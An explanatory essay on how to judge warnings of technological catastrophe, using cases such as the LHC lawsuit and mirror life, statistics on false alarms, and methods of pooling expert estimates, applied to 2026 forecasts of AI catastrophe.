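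Victorians feared that trains and electricity would cause madness and electrocution, which are local harms. There is little sign that anyone thought either technology would end the world, although people who dismiss fears about AI sometimes claim that people did. The Victorians' mistakes are therefore poor evidence about warnings of global catastrophe.

Rachel Carson, a writer trained as a marine biologist, warned in *Silent Spring* (1962) that DDT and other pesticides were killing wildlife. Chemical companies attacked the book, but researchers later confirmed that DDT thins the eggshells of birds of prey. Her suggestion that pesticides also caused cancer in people has been much harder to settle.

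In March 2008 two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. One of them, Walter Wagner, cited a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, answered with safety analyses by physicists. The court dismissed the case, and the collider has been running at high energy since 2010. The warning was almost certainly a false alarm, but it is less clear how confident the physicists should have been before they switched the machine on.

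### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

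Scientists first warned in 1992 against trying to create mirror life, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Others were enthusiastic. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes a book in which the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed that mirror organisms would be safe to experiment with because they wouldn't interact with other life, and that industry could use them without fear of infection.

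In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria should never exist. They reasoned that immune systems, viruses and many predators recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and so might fail to recognise mirror ones. The bacteria could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, spread through soil and water, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Church had thought mirror life's isolation would make it safe, but that isolation would also leave it with few natural enemies.

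This warning is stronger evidence than one from habitual critics of biotechnology, because some of the 38 had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. But the warning from biologists in 1974 also went against their own interests, and it was wrong.

The warning quickly changed what scientists were willing to do. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out funding work aimed at mirror life, and that participants at a 2025 conference signed an appeal against it. Think Global Health published an article whose authors knew of no remaining research with that goal. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisers said the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built some of the parts.

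Reports of a consensus on the risks of mirror life need some care, because some come from people who hold the view they describe as widely shared. John Glass, whom Smithsonian magazine quotes as saying that "pretty much everybody agrees" that mirror life would be bad, signed the 2024 warning. So did David Relman, a co-author of *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), which describes an emerging scientific consensus on the risks. Both may still be right about the consensus.

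The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image molecules and is trying to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) asks how close anyone is to making a mirror organism. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes his answer that this is "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and reports that he and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early research. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes two symposia in Japan that also favoured rules based on evidence and open discussion over strict rules set in advance.

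Zhu has an interest in keeping mirror-molecule research legal, but he also knows better than almost anyone how hard the ribosome is to build, so his opinion on how soon mirror life could exist deserves a lot of weight. His view on timing is close to that of Adamala and colleagues, who think mirror life is at least a decade away and want no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. The quoted objections deal much less with what a mirror bacterium would do once it existed.

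Immunologists know more about how the immune system would respond to mirror bacteria. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some ordinary bacteria have capsules made of mirror-image amino acids, and that a vaccine containing such a capsule material produces antibodies. The immune system would therefore have some defence, though it would probably lose some of its most important responses. Researchers also have a harmless way to learn more, which physicists studying uranium in 1939 did not. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients, which should be about as hard for them as growing on ordinary nutrients would be for mirror bacteria.

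### Counting the false alarms

A few chosen examples can support almost any view of warnings, so researchers have tried to count cases. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, has 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In every one, officials had an early warning and did too little. The editors asked industry representatives for cases in which officials had acted on a danger that wasn't real, but received none they thought suitable.

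For the agency's second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, went looking for such examples themselves. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They then compared each one with the latest scientific reviews:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
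| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

In the swine flu case, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976 and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. The US government set aside $135 million for vaccines and immunised 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, but no epidemic followed. Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable given what scientists knew. The other three genuine false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of maize.

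By Hansen and Tickner's standard, critics of regulation were right to call something a false alarm in four out of 88 cases, or less than 5%. This isn't the share of all warnings that prove false, because the critics had picked out the cases themselves. A large part of their list came from a few publications, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The critics' list even included the ozone layer, in a book from 1994.

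That standard is also narrow. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know whether governments regulate too much, so they counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't count under their standard, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But large studies found no link, and many British parents refused the vaccine out of fear, so the claim should count as a false alarm when the question is how far to trust warnings.

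The result changes a great deal with such choices. Leaving out the 13 cases where the argument was really about another risk:

- If only the real risks and genuine false alarms count, 4 of 32 were false, or 13%.
- If all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, the share is 15 of 43, or 35%.
- If the 32 unsettled risks also prove harmless, it is 47 of 75, or 63%.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticises the first version of the review for calling many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. The later version seems open to the same complaint. Hansen and Tickner required at least 67% confidence that something was harmless before calling it a false alarm, but gave no matching figure for calling a risk real. Their list of real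 risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their conclusion that false alarms are rare.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample, because the researcher Edward Lawless had compiled it in the 1970s, when many of the disputes were still unresolved. It consists of 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. A review of Mazur's book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not.

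Mazur also found that warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they came when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Carson was an exception in both source and timing, since she wrote as a citizen, for readers who remembered several recent scares.

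Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there are only 31 cases. They also do not quite match the division between specialists and outsiders, because a cancer researcher who tests a food dye is an outsider to the chemistry that produced it. Mazur's results suggest that an assessor should ask whether somebody did a study, as well as what field the person works in.

### Averted harms and forgotten warnings

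In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, and very little went wrong. This could mean that the repairs worked or that they were unnecessary. Some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that part of the spending was wasted. But those countries used software that programmers elsewhere had already fixed.

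If people heed a correct warning, the outcome can look like a false alarm. The best way to tell them apart is to find a time or place without the precautions. The recombinant DNA warning is considered a false alarm because officials relaxed the rules and the feared epidemics still didn't come. The ozone warning was confirmed because researchers measured the damage while CFCs were still in wide use. If everyone heeds the warning about mirror life, nobody will ever make a mirror bacterium, so there will be no such comparison, and in a hundred years people may cite the warning as a false alarm.

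Other cases are missing from the historical record. A chemist may worry about a compound for a year, write a letter to a journal and then stop worrying, and no book will mention it. If the chemist had been right, historians would still be telling the story. Most forgotten warnings are therefore probably false, although some true warnings are also forgotten because the harm was small or someone else got the credit. A list of extinction warnings can include mistakes, averted disasters and open questions, but not a warning that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

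Even in a complete record, the share of warnings that come true would not be their likelihood ratio. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, about 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Suppose a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a tornado on a stormy afternoon. A warning raises this to 1 in 4, so its likelihood ratio is about 333. The warning is very strong evidence, but it is still usually wrong because tornadoes are rare.

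The same calculation works for technologies if someone assumes a figure for how many are dangerous:

likelihood ratio = (true warnings ÷ false warnings) ÷ (odds that a technology is dangerous)

Suppose that one new technology in ten is seriously dangerous, which gives odds of 1 to 9, and that no technology attracts more than one warning. Mazur's 18 true and 13 false warnings then give a ratio of (18 ÷ 13) × 9, or 12.5. The table starts from his figures and adds made-up numbers of missing cases:

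| Assumption | True | False | Share true | Likelihood ratio | A 1% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | 18 | 13 | 58% | 12.5 | 11% |
| 5 "false" warnings were averted harms | 23 | 8 | 74% | 26 | 21% |
| People forgot 50 false warnings | 18 | 63 | 22% | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| Both of these | 23 | 58 | 28% | 3.6 | 3.5% |
| People forgot 150 false warnings | 18 | 163 | 10% | 1.0 | 1% |

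The same 31 cases are consistent with warnings being very informative, worthless, or anything in between. The likelihood ratio also depends on the assumed share of technologies that are dangerous. If one in three is dangerous, the complete record gives a ratio of only 2.8. History can rule out extreme views, such as that warnings are nearly always wrong, but it can't provide a precise ratio.

The record of reassurances is no better. The European Environment Agency's first volume describes many dangers that officials took too lightly, but nobody has listed the thousands of products that experts correctly called safe. Anyone who cites the railway doctors as a reason to ignore warnings should also remember Lovelock, who knew more about CFCs in the air than almost anyone and still underestimated their danger.

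### When the calculated risk is tiny

Specialists sometimes reassure people with a calculation instead of a judgment. No physicist has published a probability that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote one of the safety analyses, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1).

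Nobody should be that confident, because a safety report can contain a mistake, like the calculation about igniting the atmosphere. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for the risk. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, the report's own figure is only P(X given A), and:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

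Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these chances gives a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

Probably more than one argument in 1,000 is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones do. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A flaw can be in the calculation, as when a spacecraft was lost in 1999 because two teams used different units. It can also be in the model, as with the lithium in the Castle Bravo test, or in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated far too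 young an age for the Earth, 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rock.

Physicists have made such a mistake about colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that particles from space have been colliding at high energy for billions of years without destroying the stars and planets we can see. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

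In 2005, five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They used evidence about when planets form to correct for this, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

The later analysis of black holes, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, is better protected against error because it has three layers. The first is that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, a stable black hole would keep an electric charge, so those created by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already done their damage. If that is wrong too, the black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or be a kind that would already have destroyed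 old stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The layers aren't fully independent, since the same two people wrote them and some of the physics overlaps.

Ord and colleagues still found the safety case insufficient. They supposed society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the risk of disaster would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it bold to assume this without further argument.

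The weak point here is the chance of disaster given a flaw, because most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the machine dangerous. For example, Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the earlier analysis, and closing it lowered the estimated risk. Someone who puts the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million instead of 0.15% gets a total risk of 1 in 10 billion, or an expected loss of less than one life. A reasonable person could choose either figure or one in between, and the total risk would still be far above 10⁻⁴⁰. Wagner could therefore have fairly complained that physicists sounded too certain, but their overconfidence wasn't evidence that the collider was dangerous.

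One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own argument may be flawed. But even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in 10 million.

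Uncertainty about the argument raises the estimate only because the calculated risk is so low. If the calculated risk were extremely high, uncertainty would lower the estimate. Suppose someone's argument gives a 99.9% chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe, and a listener thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and that the risk is 5% if it is flawed. The listener's estimate should be about 90%. If the chance of a flaw were 50%, the estimate should be about 52%, however certain the person who made the argument was.

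## Combining opinions into one estimate, with AI as the example

An assessor who has corrected every source still has different estimates and usually needs to combine them into one. Counting how many people hold each view can mislead, because their opinions may not be independent. A statement with a hundred signatures isn't necessarily much stronger evidence than one with five, since the hundred signers may all have relied on the same three papers and would all be wrong if those papers were wrong.

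### What a hundred signatures are worth

The *effective number of opinions* is how many independent opinions a group of partly dependent ones is worth. Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging the estimates cancels the errors that the experts don't share and leaves the ones they do. In terms of variance, the usual measure of how large errors are:

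variance of the average = variance of one opinion × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

If the experts were independent, the variance would simply be divided by their number. The group is therefore worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

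At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts count as about three independent ones, and another 900 add almost nothing. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) arrives at the same limit. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, call such limits "remarkably low".

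Correlation between experts reduces the weight of their warnings in the same way. In the *Tell Me Why* (2025) model of *n* equally correlated experts, a listener should add up the logarithms of the experts' likelihood ratios and divide the total by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two experts. A hundred independent warnings with a ratio of 1.6 each would raise a 10% estimate of danger to near-certainty. If ρ is 0.3, the same hundred warnings have a combined ratio of about 4.6, which raises the estimate to 34%.

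The correlation that matters, ρ, is between experts' errors, not their opinions. Astronomers agree about the next eclipse because they are right, so their agreement is no reason to discount them. Nobody can measure shared errors for a technology with no track record. According to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022), if experts can depend on one another in any way, the number of past cases needed to learn the best way to combine their opinions grows exponentially with the number of experts. The assessor therefore has to guess ρ, but can still see that it matters much more than the number of signatures.

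An extra opinion from a different background is worth more than another from the same one. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) finds that when experts fall into separate clusters, the best method is to average within each cluster and then take a weighted average of the results. Suppose an assessor has opinions from 100 specialists and 10 superforecasters, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them. The specialists count as 3.3 independent opinions and the superforecasters as 2.7, so the two groups should get nearly equal weight.

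### Whether followers add anything

Goldman argues that some agreement is worthless, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who has counted the guru's opinion should not also count the followers' opinions, however many followers there are. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects this as a general principle and gives a qualified defence of relying on the number of people who agree. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with the case of a weather forecaster whom many sensible people trust. These people repeat every forecast, but they chose this forecaster because they know the forecaster's record, and they may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology.

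The earlier source was equally likely to be a 90%-accurate expert or a coin-flipper, and its warning had a ratio of 2.3. A neighbour who knows nothing about the technology but something about people might follow the expert 80% of the time and the coin-flipper 40% of the time. If this neighbour repeats the warning, the ratio rises to 3.3, because the source is now more likely to be the expert. A second such neighbour who judged the source independently and also repeated the warning would raise it to 4.6. More neighbours could not raise it above 9, the ratio for a source that is certainly the expert, because their judgments add information only about who the source is.

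Goldman's mathematics holds in this example. The neighbour would repeat 66% of the source's correct warnings but only 47% of its mistaken ones, which meets Goldman's condition for adding support. Goldman is right that blind copying adds nothing, but as Coady points out, people who copy an expert's opinion may have chosen the expert carefully.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes a test that covers both kinds of follower by asking whether the listener could have predicted the agreement in advance. In one of his examples, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, it is about equally likely to be either, because anyone who knew one strut-watcher's answer could have predicted the others' answers.

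The same test works for signatures on a statement about AI risk. A reader can predict that someone who has worked for years at an organisation founded to prevent AI disasters will sign, and should learn little from that signature. A signature from a researcher who used to dismiss the danger is harder to predict, so it is stronger evidence.

### Three ways to pool estimates

The simplest method is to average the probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, which average 1.7%.

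Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

√(0.003815 × 0.03093) = 0.0109, a probability of 1.1%

Averaging probabilities suits a listener who thinks one group is right but can't tell which. Averaging log-odds suits a listener who thinks both groups have made rough estimates of the same risk, each of which could be too high or too low by some multiple. Another advantage of averaging log-odds is that if new evidence leads both groups to multiply their odds by the same ratio, the pooled odds change by that ratio too.

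The weakness of averaging log-odds is that one very small estimate can dominate the result. If the superforecasters had said 0.0001% instead of 0.38%, the log-odds average would have fallen from 1.1% to 0.02%, and the ordinary average only from 1.7% to 1.5%. This matters because people give far lower estimates when the organisers ask for "1 in X" instead of a percentage.

The choice of method also matters more when the groups are further apart. In the institute's later study of 22 people, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the two sides' estimates of existential catastrophe as 20% and 0.12%:

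| Estimates | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3%, equal weights | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.38% and 3%, three-quarters of the weight on 3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.12% and 20%, equal weights | 10% | 1.7% |

When an assessor splits a risk into parts, pooling the estimates of each part can give a different total from pooling the experts' totals. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate an amount in euros per worker, the number of workers, and the total. Each expert's total is the product of their other two figures. The average amount is €103,000 and the average number of workers is 30 million, which gives a total of €3,090 billion, but the average of the experts' totals is €3,016 billion. Medians have the same problem. The assessor should either pool the parts and calculate the total from them or pool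 only the totals, and say which they did.

The remaining method is to weight experts by tested performance. Its best-known version is the *classical model* of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk. It works as follows:

1. An analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' field, with answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't.
2. Each expert gives a range for every answer, with a stated chance (usually 90%) that it contains the true value.
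3. The analyst scores how well the ranges fit the true values and how narrow they are, and multiplies the two scores to get a weight.
4. The experts then answer the real question, and the analyst takes the weighted average.

The weights can be very unequal. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities should capture the truth about 18 times. The chance that such an expert captures 16 or fewer is 13%, but the chance of 10 or fewer is only about 7 in a million. Cooke's calibration score is roughly this kind of probability, so an expert who captured 16 could get thousands of times the weight of one who captured 10. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that in many studies one expert ends up with all the weight.

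Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017 and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one when they scored both on the questions used to set the weights. The advantage was smaller when they held some questions back for scoring. The model also assumes that experts judge independently, which may not be true even in a small group. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), which had only three experts, one pair tended to err in the same direction and another pair in opposite directions.

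Performance weights would help most with the parts of the AI question that resolve quickly. The tournament's scored questions justified giving experts about three-quarters of the weight on the speed of progress. But no calibration questions with known answers exist for whether AI will kill large numbers of people, so there is no tested reason to depart from equal weights for the two groups on that question.

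### The 2026 estimates for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes in Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. As in the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and the panel estimated the chance of one that AI causes directly. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were:

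| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get one figure for 2100, an assessor needs a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, says the average expert gave rapid progress 23% and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is 5%, the total is:

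0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.23 × 10% = 5.3%

The weights are questionable because the panel asked its members what share of them would later choose each scenario, which isn't quite the same as the scenario's probability. The experts also answered in 2025, and AI has since advanced faster than most of them expected. An assessor who now gives rapid progress 50%, the middle case 40% and slow progress 10% gets an estimate of 7.2%.

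The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe of this size was 2.1% in the 2022 tournament. That may be too low, because superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI is improving. Averaging the 2.1% with the experts' 7.2%, weighted equally, gives 4.7% using probabilities and 3.9% using log-odds. A reasonable working figure before any discount is 4%.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters therefore thought serious accidents and attacks at least as likely as experts did, although in the 2022 tournament they were much more doubtful than experts that AI would kill a large part of humanity.

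Pooling is easy here because the experts' and superforecasters' figures average 66% by either method. Including the public with equal weight would lower this to 56%, but the public's poor record on the speed of AI progress is a reason to give it less weight. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. The pooled estimate of the chance that it happens by then is therefore about one in three, and people can plan for that without settling the argument about extinction.

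### The MIT Delphi study

A much larger group of experts gave more alarming figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by an MIT-led team that used the *Delphi method*. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study had 272 participants and three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

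Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapon design. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce that to 12%, but even with such precautions they put no risk below 5%.

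These figures are hard to reconcile with the panel's. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. That estimate covers all AI risks combined, and the threshold for a harm event was only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi participants gave a higher chance of a catastrophe from a single risk. Their definition included harms to rights and democracy that the panel's did not, which probably explains part of the difference.

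Who took part may explain some of the rest. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 20% completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may be more worried than other experts.

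The study also provides less certainty than readers might expect from 272 experts. At ρ = 0.3, 272 experts count as 3.3 independent opinions and 34 experts as 3.1. Showing participants one another's answers probably increased the correlation, although it may also have corrected some misunderstandings. The published range for the 21.5% figure, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't allow for errors they all share. If about 100 people rated that risk, allowing for a correlation of 0.3 would make the range more than five times as wide, from nearly zero to almost 50%.

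Readers also can't simply add up the risks, because the same war or cyberattack could count under several headings. If 18 catastrophes each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would be 85% likely, but that calculation ignores the overlap. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

### How a discount changes the estimate

Selection and financial interests are reasons to discount these opinions, but a discount needs something to move the estimate towards. That is the assessor's own starting estimate, without any testimony. With no discount, the assessor adopts the pooled 4%. With a total discount, they keep the starting estimate. A moderate discount can be halfway between the two in log-odds:

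| Starting estimate | No discount | Moderate discount | Total discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% | 6.4% | 10% |

In the bottom row, distrusting the experts makes AI look more dangerous, because this assessor was more worried than the experts to begin with and has disregarded their lower estimate. People usually assume that such distrust makes AI look safer. Discounting the experts completely leaves an assessor with their original estimate, so the result is zero only if they started at zero.

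An assessor can discount the experts alone if the reason applies only to them. Someone who objects to selection among AI researchers can consistently drop the experts' 7.2% and keep the superforecasters' 2.1%. The objection that nobody can forecast the distant future applies to both groups, so it doesn't justify dropping only the experts' estimate.

To see which decisions would change, suppose that a precaution reduces the risk by a tenth. A catastrophe would kill at least 820 million people, a tenth of the world's population. If a government values preventing each death at $1 million (a made-up and fairly low figure), the precaution is worth its cost when the risk is above:

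cost ÷ (0.1 × 820 million × $1 million)

| Cost of the precaution | Worth it if the risk is above | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, perhaps for independent testing | 0.01% | Everyone in the table above |
| $1 trillion, perhaps for a long delay in releasing models | 1.2% | Anyone who doesn't discount, and those who start at 1% or 10% and discount moderately, or at 10% and discount totally |
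| $5 trillion, perhaps for a halt of several years | 6.1% | Only those who start at 10% and discount the experts |

How far to trust experts therefore doesn't affect whether the cheap precaution is worth taking, but it does determine whether the trillion-dollar one is for anyone whose initial estimate of the risk was 1% or less. Only pessimists who distrust the experts would favor the most expensive precaution, a halt, though it might reduce the risk by more than a tenth, which would lower the threshold for justifying it.

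In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require precautions. The study's 21.5% figure is well above that threshold. But an assessor who started at 2% and applied a moderate discount would arrive at 7%, so the discount could determine whether precautions are required.

### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

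The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to this calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. Another is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but no such theory exists for how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of extinction estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

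They also argue that a good forecasting record doesn't make these numbers reliable. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never says anything below 1%, that one will hugely exaggerate very unlikely dangers. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of the other scoring better. Pooling forecasts also doesn't correct a bias that most forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

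They are right about track records, and that is a good reason not to treat the 4% as a measurement. It also means that a good record is no reason to trust an estimate of one in a million. They are less convincing when they argue that, if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the forecasting specialists' do and the AI experts' don't, because domain experts forecast worse. The two groups were almost equally accurate on the tournament's first 38 questions.

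Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 4% isn't one. They therefore want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. In their view, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, so they don't examine reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk.

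A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader also thought that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to take precautions. If it rejects the trillion-dollar precaution in the example because of the cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 1.2%, even if no official has written that number down. Officials may have other reasons to reject it, such as the lack of public consent, but they still have to weigh the cost against the risk. Writing down the probability at least lets other people see which assumption to dispute.

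Another reader pointed out that even an accurate forecast can mislead if it assumes people will respond to the danger. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, a forecast might put the danger near zero because people would try to deflect it. Cancelling the deflection because the forecast was low would be a mistake. Estimates of AI risk probably also assume some precautions, and forecasters rarely say which, so the 4% may be too low as a guide to what would happen without them. The Delphi study avoided part of this problem by asking for separate estimates with and without new precautions, but it described the precautions so briefly that participants may have imagined different ones.

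Because the expensive decisions depend so heavily on the starting estimate, a government could take the cheap precautions now and say in advance what would justify more. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to find suitable signs, then asked eight superforecasters how much each possible event would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. On average, the superforecasters expected its answer to provide about 6% of the information that knowing the final outcome would, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions from forecasting websites.
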